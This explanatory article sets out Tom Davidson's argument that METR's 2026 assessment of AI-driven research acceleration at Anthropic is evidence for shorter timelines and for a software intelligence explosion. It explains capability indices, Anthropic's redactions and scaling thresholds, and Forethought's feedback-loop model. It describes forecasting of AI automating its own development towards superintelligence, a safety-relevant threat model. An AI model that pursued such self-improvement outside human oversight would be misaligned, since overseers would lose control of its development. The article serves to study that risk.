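# Tom Davidson's argument that METR's 2026 findings make an intelligence explosion more likely

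## The argument and the two claims it separates

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do that research faster, and the cycle continues until it produces superintelligence. *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario by a group of forecasters, defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines.

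For decades there was little of this cycle to observe. As late as March 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) noted in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that humans still did almost all the thinking that went into improving AI. On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported METR's main estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI itself was much of the reason.

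Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, draws two conclusions from METR's findings. He argues that they are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research without human researchers, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. He thinks many people have taken in only the first conclusion. He does not find the evidence for an explosion overwhelming, and writes that it "could still go either way".

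Davidson says the evidence in the METR report moved him, and he had already set out a detailed position in writing. According to his Forethought staff profile, *Tom Davidson*, he was previously a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy and a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and since March 2025 he has written or co-written a series of papers on whether automated AI research would be self-reinforcing.

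Davidson published *Updates from METR report* (2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong on 12 November and a revised version in Forethought's newsletter on 18 November. Both versions have the same structure and reach the same verdicts, "strong" for timelines and "moderate" for the explosion, but the later one is more cautious. On LessWrong he wrote without qualification that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. In the newsletter he made that claim conditional on taking the METR report at face value, and he left open whether the speed-up came from better help with coding, better performance at research or something else. He also cut a closing remark that humanity could not handle even a doubled or tripled pace of progress. Most of his other revisions soften his claims about particular steps in the feedback loop, and the newsletter version is the better guide to what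 he thinks.

### Research, compute and capability scores

AI research and development, or AI research for short, covers the whole cycle of improving AI: formulating a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running the test and refining the result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic report, gives a simple account of what this work contributes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of two quantities: training compute, which is the computing power a company spends on training its final models, and the efficiency of its algorithms, which are the methods by which models learn and work. Anthropic has sometimes called better algorithms "compute multipliers" because they get more out of the same hardware. A company that trains with three times the compute, using algorithms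 twice as efficient, gets the effect of six times the compute.

Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, and the tests also use computing power. A company has a limited supply of this "experiment compute", however many ideas its researchers have. Data also matter. Davidson and colleagues use "software" to mean every improvement other than extra compute, including training methods, artificially generated training data and techniques that let a finished model think for longer.

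To say that models improve "twice as fast", someone needs a scale. Epoch AI, a research group, produces one in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. Harder benchmarks tell more about a strong model, and the statistical method behind the index infers their difficulty from the results. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A rise of ten points per year therefore has no meaning by itself. A change from ten points per year to twenty does, since it shows that progress on the scale has doubled in pace. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, for its estimate. (Davidson, as he notes on his own page, *Tom Davidson*, sits on Epoch's board.)

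### Full automation, speed-ups and acceleration

Full automation of AI research is the point when AI can do all of this work without human researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe systems that independently handle the entire development cycle, including the choice of research questions. A model that writes nearly all of a company's code does not meet this description if people still decide which experiments to run. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach this or another milestone, and "shorter timelines" means expecting the milestone sooner than before.

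Full automation would almost certainly make progress faster, but an intelligence explosion also requires progress to accelerate. If a company now makes what used to be a year's progress every six months, and stays at that pace, its progress is twice as fast but not accelerating. It would be accelerating if the first such step took six months, the next three months and the one after that six weeks. Davidson and colleagues define accelerating progress as each increment of capability arriving more quickly than the last. METR's headline estimate compares one year's pace with the previous year's, so on its own it measures a speed-up and doesn't show whether the pace would keep rising.

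Davidson asks that question about software alone, namely whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating if the stock of computing hardware stopped growing. If it could, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. AI might also speed up its own development by designing better chips or running the factories that make them, and Davidson and colleagues treat those as separate feedback loops. The software loop gets the most attention because it needs no new factories. Eth and Davidson thought it could yield far more advanced systems within months of full automation.

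### Three probabilities

To update on evidence is to change the probability one gives a claim after learning something new. The size of the update depends on how much more one would have expected the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who goes from 5% to 30% has updated strongly but still thinks the claim is probably false. Davidson describes his updates without giving percentages. For a starting probability, readers have to go back to March 2025, when he and his colleagues put the chance that the software loop would by itself sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside any human decision to slow AI down.

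That 50% is a conditional probability. It assumes that AI has already automated the research, and it carries no date. It differs from the chance that full automation happens by, say, the end of 2028, which is a matter of timelines. And it differs from the chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028, which is what most people have in mind when they ask how worried to be. Roughly, the dated chance of an explosion is the product of the other two:

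chance of an explosion by a date ≈ chance of full automation by that date × chance of an explosion given full automation

The product is approximate ("≈") because it assumes that an explosion would start as soon as automation is complete and would be equally likely whether automation comes early or late. The table below illustrates the relation with invented numbers, not Davidson's. Its last column assumes a 90% chance in every row that full automation happens this century.

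| | Full automation by end of 2028 | Explosion, given full automation | Explosion by end of 2028 | Explosion this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Only timelines shorten | 50% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| Both forecasts change | 50% | 60% | 30% | 54% |

In the middle row, the chance of an explosion by 2028 rises from 10% to 25% only because full automation is expected sooner. Nobody has learned anything about what happens after that, and the chance of an explosion this century stays the same. Someone who reads the METR report and becomes more worried about an explosion in the next two years may have changed only their estimate of when full automation will arrive.

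Davidson's second claim is that the chance of an explosion given full automation, which the middle row holds constant, also goes up. If it rises from 50% to 60%, as it does here, the near-term figure rises by a further five points and the figure for the century rises too. This part of the update applies even to someone who was already sure that full automation would come in 2027. An argument for shorter timelines would not change their view, but they could still learn that the feedback loop is stronger than they believed.

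Davidson separated these two claims long before the METR report. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated about a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them in less than a year, and about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. These estimates were conditional on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) arriving by 2100, so someone could accept them and expect it to arrive in either 2030 or 2090.

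One can accept the claim about timelines and reject the one about what follows. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's faster progress is evidence only about the automation of AI research. He writes that people who doubt superintelligence would soon follow that automation usually point to other obstacles, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI research, and that METR did not study those obstacles. He is right that the METR report contains no direct observation of what happens after full automation, since nobody has reached it. Davidson therefore has to argue indirectly. Parts of the feedback loop already operate while people are still involved, and he treats their strength now as a clue to their strength later.

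### Early or late, accelerating or fading

Timing and acceleration are separate, so they can combine in four ways. In one, full automation comes early, at the end of 2027, and progress then accelerates. The steps take six months, then three months, then six weeks, and superintelligence arrives during 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect something close to this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Davidson describes himself as less bullish than they are.

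Full automation could come just as early and the feedback loop could still fade, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find and the better AI only partly makes up for it. Progress would then jump to a higher pace and stay there as long as compute keeps growing. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson's quick best guess for this case is that software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing compute for the rest, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3). At that rate, a decade's worth of progress takes a little under five years. Davidson ends both versions of his post with a reminder that this is a great deal of change even without an explosion.

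In a later scenario, AI writes almost all the code through the 2030s but stays poor at judging which ideas deserve a large experiment, so people remain necessary until 2040. If progress accelerates from there, the steps again take six months, three months and six weeks. Governments have had thirteen more years to prepare, but the explosion is just as fast. If the feedback loop weakens instead, full automation in 2040 roughly doubles the pace of progress in a world long accustomed to AI, and any superintelligence comes after years of fast but steady improvement.

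An argument for shorter timelines shifts probability from the two futures that begin in 2040 to the two that begin in 2027. Davidson's further claim shifts it from the fading futures to the accelerating ones, regardless of when they begin.

### The feedback loop in outline

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. A higher capability score leads to more research labour, meaning the thinking and coding that people and AI put into AI research, adjusted for quality and speed. More research labour leads to more research effort, the combined effect of that labour and experiment compute. More research effort then raises the capability score again. An earlier model of his, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated much the same loop with a constant amount of experiment compute. For each stage, Davidson asks whether the METR report is a reason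 to think it is stronger than previously believed.

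## What METR found at Anthropic

Davidson takes his new evidence for all three stages from a single investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying records that outsiders rarely see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes METR's list of these records, which includes internal measurements from the main phases of training, the compute used for each phase, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. The team also saw figures on headcount and staff use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

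Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR had worked under tighter terms weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, that Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication and that they worked only from the company's internal risk report.

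METR's access still had gaps. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check could have helped here because moving compute towards capabilities can speed up progress without any help from AI. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

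### From benchmark scores to a slope

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners need to separate how able the students are from how hard the questions are. Each model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty. A third number, the steepness, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Together they predict a score:

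expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 150 should score about 73% and a model at 160 about 88%. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known results. Two models' index scores can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests. The index can therefore place a model from early 2024 and one from late 2026 on the same scale, although hardly any benchmark is suitable for both.

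The curve flattens near the top. On the same imaginary benchmark, a model at 180 should score 98.2% and a model at 190 should score 99.3%. A ten-point difference in capability changes the score by only about one percentage point, and a few faulty questions could change it as much. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes capability hardest to estimate for the newest models, the ones that determine the recent trend.

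The shape of the curve also implies that most of a benchmark's tasks are of middling difficulty and only a few are very hard. If a benchmark has a long tail of very hard tasks, going from 95% to 98% takes a bigger gain in capability than the formula implies, and recent models have improved by more than the index shows. If the tail is short, they have improved by less. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that changing the assumption about task difficulty moves METR's estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

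To measure how fast the models improved, METR plotted their scores against time. For a model that Anthropic never released, it could use the date when most employees gained access. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph in several ways, reads the recent line as climbing by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier line climbed by about 15 points a year. METR calls the change an acceleration, though two straight lines with different slopes show only a single increase in pace.

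### How large the speed-up is

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on assumptions about task difficulty, and varying them gives results from 1.1, which would mean very little acceleration, to 2.9.

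Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most of the team shared this view. METR says it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgement concerns well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly define success and grade the result. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader, messier work.

Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier document that accompanied one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and that adding newer unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. More importantly, the unreleased models help show whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models, and based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with that model and otherwise continued at the old pace.

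A one-time jump can look much like a faster pace over a short period. Suppose models normally gain 15 points a year and one unusual model adds an extra 10. The total gain that year is 25 points, about 1.7 times the normal pace, but the next year it returns to 15. Telling the two cases apart requires models that come after the jump, and METR had access to some that the public had never seen. Those models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible than a one-time jump.

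Both explanations can also be partly right. dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the figure is 1.69. These figures come from one person's redrawings of a graph with wide error bars, but they suggest a speed-up of about 1.6 or 1.7 times even if there was also a jump.

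*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, considered whether the jump came from Anthropic training a larger model with more compute than its trend would predict. If so, the pace would fall back once compute returned to its trend. METR later wrote that it was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, which counts strongly against compute as the explanation for the steeper slope. It is less clear whether METR also meant to rule out a larger-than-usual training run as the cause of one model's jump, a doubt dprkay also raises.

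The result that fits the headline estimate of 1.9 least well is the 1.4 METR gets when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's own earlier figures understate how fast progress was before October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before then, and a company recovering from a slow stretch appears to speed up even if its research hasn't changed. If so, 1.9 is too high because it compares the present with an unusually weak period.

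The second reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Other companies' earlier scores would then have risen faster than their models' real abilities, so including them would make the old pace look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be too low. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. Both could be true if the company pays less attention to public benchmarks than its rivals do and more to its own. Outsiders cannot settle this without the individual scores, so 1.4 should be treated as more than a minor qualification to 1.9.

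### How much of it comes from AI

Buying more hardware is the most obvious way for a company to speed up without AI, but METR excludes faster growth in training compute. Most of the speed-up must therefore come from better algorithms and data, whether people or AI produced them. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the present speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but describes this judgement as substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

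Together, the two estimates imply that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If AI supplies 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72, which gives a pace of 1.72 times the old one. If AI and the other causes each multiplied the pace instead, AI's factor would be 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

The figure is uncertain because both of its inputs are. The table below uses the first method to show the pace from AI alone for several of METR's estimates, with AI's share at 80% and at 50%, the lowest share that could roughly count as a majority.

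| Overall pace compared with before | AI alone, if its share is 50% | AI alone, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The calculation also combines an average since October 2025 (the 1.9) with a figure for October 2026 (the 80%). METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, AI's average share over the year was below 80%, and 1.7 overstates its average effect.

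The slope could have stayed the same while its cause changed if AI's help grew about as fast as the other causes faded, though that would be something of a coincidence. Alternatively, the pace may have risen during the year, with the data too noisy to show it. dprkay leans towards this second view, guessing that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached about twice as fast only recently. In that case AI's present effect could be 1.7 or more, and progress would already have been accelerating in the strict sense. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

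Hiring is the best documented of the other causes. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it, and one calls it probably the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, so readers know only that it was not AI. Human inventions can also change a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers introduced the first ones in 2024, when people still did almost all of the thinking in AI research. Faster improvement in capabilities is therefore weak evidence of automation unless other evidence connects the two.

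One researcher interviewed by METR recalled that some experiments were never run because coding a single idea could take a day or two. With AI's help, staff now test far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and METR's own research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

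For now AI contributes mostly by helping people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. The 1.7 figure measures progress, and the increase in research labour behind it is probably much larger, because labour is only one of several inputs to progress.

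### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

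The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can see the AECI trend and argue about it, as dprkay did, but they cannot see why METR chose a figure near 2 when the public analysis allows anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% figure is even harder to assess. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI.

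METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent a further increase in pace over the next 12 months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats this as one reason to take the assessment seriously despite its limits. But the same problem affects this finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. The public therefore cannot tell how hard METR looked for each one or how close any of them might be. The finding also covers only one year. Davidson needs this finding for his second stage, where a shortage of experiment compute could cancel the benefit of extra labour.

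Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public numbers it was allowed to present. METR's conclusions do suggest that the withheld evidence pointed in the same direction as AECI. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. It makes more sense to treat METR's judgement as the opinion of a well-placed, unpaid observer than to assume that the withheld evidence would settle the question.

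### The August risk report and the figure of 1.97

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's public and private statements in one place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the dangers of automated AI research among other subjects, and METR read both the public version and a private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible.

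METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it would also fit a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.3. The 1.97 is close to the 1.9 from AECI, but both numbers rely on Anthropic's data about its own models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate sources.

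The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic built it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. As Cotra explains, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

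In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's main assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it. That is less certain than the headline figure suggests, because the threshold uses Anthropic's fastest earlier pace as the baseline. If the months before October 2025 were slow for Anthropic, its present pace could be 1.9 times its pace then and still fall well short of twice its earlier best.

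## When automated research would keep accelerating

After full automation, progress would keep accelerating only if better AI added research labour faster than new ideas became harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month on hardware that never changes. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two such researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take two months, one and a half months,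 a little over one month, and so on. Taken literally, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and slows if it grows by more. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If the work exactly doubles, twice as many researchers finish it in the same time, and progress continues at a constant exponential rate.

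Davidson and colleagues cite the human population as a case where a feedback loop was strong enough to keep growth accelerating for a long time, because more people also came up with more ideas for growing food. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960.

### Deriving the condition

Let A be the efficiency of a company's AI software, L its research labour and E its research effort. The stock of computing hardware stays fixed. With "∝" meaning "is proportional to", three relations describe the loop:

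L ∝ A^a

E ∝ L^s

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent a measures how much research labour increases as software improves. Doubling A doubles labour if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The exponent s measures how much more labour raises research effort when experiment compute stays fixed. If s is 1, the fixed compute is no obstacle, but if s is 0.5, labour has to quadruple for effort to double.

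The other two exponents describe the research itself. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up software progress. It is usually below 1 because people or AI systems working at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate from a given amount of effort.

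Putting the first relation into the second gives E ∝ A^(a × s). Putting that into the third gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a × s × λ − β)

If the exponent on the right is positive, A grows faster as it gets larger, and progress accelerates. If it is negative, progress slows down. Dividing by β gives the condition for acceleration:

a × s × (λ/β) > 1

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (the total so far) doubles. If research effort grows by 10% a year and r is 1.5, efficiency can keep growing by about 15% a year.

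Because the condition depends on a product, a high value for one factor can make up for a low value for another. If r is 2, a is 1 and scarce compute limits s to 0.4, the product is 0.8 and progress fades. If better software turns out to supply more labour, so that a is 1.5, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates, even though compute is just as scarce.

By the same algebra, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − a × s × λ) times as long as the one before. If β = 1 and a × s × λ = 1.2, that factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If the product is 0.8, the factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer. The table below shows both cases and the borderline case between them, assuming the first doubling takes 100 days.

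| Product | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Doublings completed in one year | Doublings completed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87 days | 76 days | 57 days | 29 days | 4 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 3 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 115 days | 132 days | 174 days | 348 days | 3 | 5 |

After one year, the accelerating case is only one doubling ahead of the fading case, a gap that noisy capability scores could easily hide. After two years, software has become about a million times as efficient in the accelerating case and 32 times as efficient in the fading case. A short record of fast progress is therefore poor evidence about which case is happening.

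### Davidson's stages and Forethought's model

Davidson's post on the METR report gives no equations, so matching a to his first stage (capability to labour), s to his second (labour to effort) and λ/β to his third (effort to capability) is an illustration. It simplifies in two ways. First, his loop starts from a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas A is an efficiency. The two are interchangeable only if a given rise in the score always corresponds to the same multiplication of A. Second, the exponents are held constant, though they could change. For example, if compute became a serious obstacle only after labour had grown tenfold, s would fall along the way, and a product that began above 1 could drop below it.

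Forethought's model from August 2025 has the same form. Research labour is proportional to the level of software, so a is 1. This follows from Forethought's units, in which software "doubles" whenever an improvement is as useful for AI research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Research input is labour to the power α (alpha) multiplied by compute to the power 1 − α. Since compute is constant, α is equivalent to s. Forethought defines its own measure of returns, r_cog ("cog" for cognitive labour), as λα/β. This corresponds to the whole product a × s × (λ/β) rather than to λ/β alone, so research accelerates only if r_cog is above 1.

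Forethought's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β. The ratio λ/β is then 2.4, and the limited supply of compute halves it to an r_cog of 1.2. This matches the top row of the table, but the acceleration is much gentler because β is 0.25 instead of 1. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. Software would have to double about 20 times before the pace of progress itself doubled, compared with five times in the table.

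The choice of units also affects which stage appears strong. Suppose A stands for training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies, because a company can use the gain to train a smarter model. In those units, a is about 2 and λ/β is half as large, so their product is unchanged. Two people using different units could therefore disagree about whether stage one or stage three is strong but agree about whether progress will accelerate.

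### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that produced it. Eth and Davidson make a crude estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became about 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% per year. This gives an r of 4, which they advise treating with particular caution.

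The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field and estimated that efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not exclude a value below 1. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for solving optimisation problems) and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers (programs that solve a type of logic puzzle). These three fields have less in common with today's AI because their programs mostly don't use deep learning, the technique behind language models.

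Even the figure of 1.4 depends on a rough measure of research. Epoch AI counted researchers who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, which doesn't capture changes in their ability. Compute also grew over the same period. If part of the gain came from running more experiments, dividing by the growth in researchers alone overstates their contribution, and extra researchers would achieve less if compute stopped growing.

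Forethought starts from 1.4 and adjusts it in five steps:

| Consideration | Running estimate of r_cog |
|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models (×2) | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run (×1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer reach new scales of hardware with fresh, easy ideas (×9/16) | 1.7 |
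| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits (−0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. The last step assumes that software can still improve by about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and will achieve about three of them by 2030.

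The result is close enough to 1 that a small change to any step matters. For the doubling in the second row, Forethought had evidence for a factor of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other adjustments stay in the same proportions, a factor of 1.7 gives a final estimate of 1.0, exactly on the threshold, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5. Forethought also made an estimate that left out capability gains and counted only how efficiently a finished model runs, and got a value between 1 and 2. That makes the case for acceleration less dependent on the capability adjustment, though this version also leaves out some of the downward adjustments.

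Measured values of r can also be biased, for instance by algorithms that help only at larger scale, although Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that this effect is small. Estimating r as a ratio of growth rates gives the right answer when inputs and outputs have both grown steadily for a long time, which economists call a balanced growth path. Anthropic's recent burst of progress is far from such a path, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research under those conditions as future work.

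### The forecasts Forethought made in 2025

Forethought turned its median estimate of 1.2 for r into a probability by placing a range around it, from 0.4 (a third of the median) to 3.6 (three times the median), and treating equal ratios within that range as equally likely. About 58% of the distribution lies above 1, so Forethought put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly 60%. The width of the range was a judgement. If the bounds were only 1.5 times below and above the same median, the calculation would give about 72%. The March 2025 figure of about 50% reflects a slightly lower estimate of r from the same evidence, "around 1, and possibly slightly higher".

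The simulations begin when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast. This immediately raises research labour 900-fold. Compute then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety. Forethought varied four inputs. Besides r_cog, the most important are the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software.

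For the initial speed-up, Forethought used a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. One of its methods applies the model directly. Having 30 times as many researchers work in parallel multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some work and share the same compute. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because speed adds no duplication. Together, these changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers whom Forethought cites estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that mean corresponds to software improving 10 times as fast. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports the same range of 2 to 20 from interviews with AI researchers, who expected that a shortage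 of compute for experiments would probably hold progress back. Forethought chose a median below most of its estimates partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 computing operations, compared with perhaps 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime of learning. That gap is four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six. It then adds four to ten more because human learning is far from ideal. For example, people take in little data by the standards of AI training, and much of it is irrelevant to their work. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which would be 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude per year.

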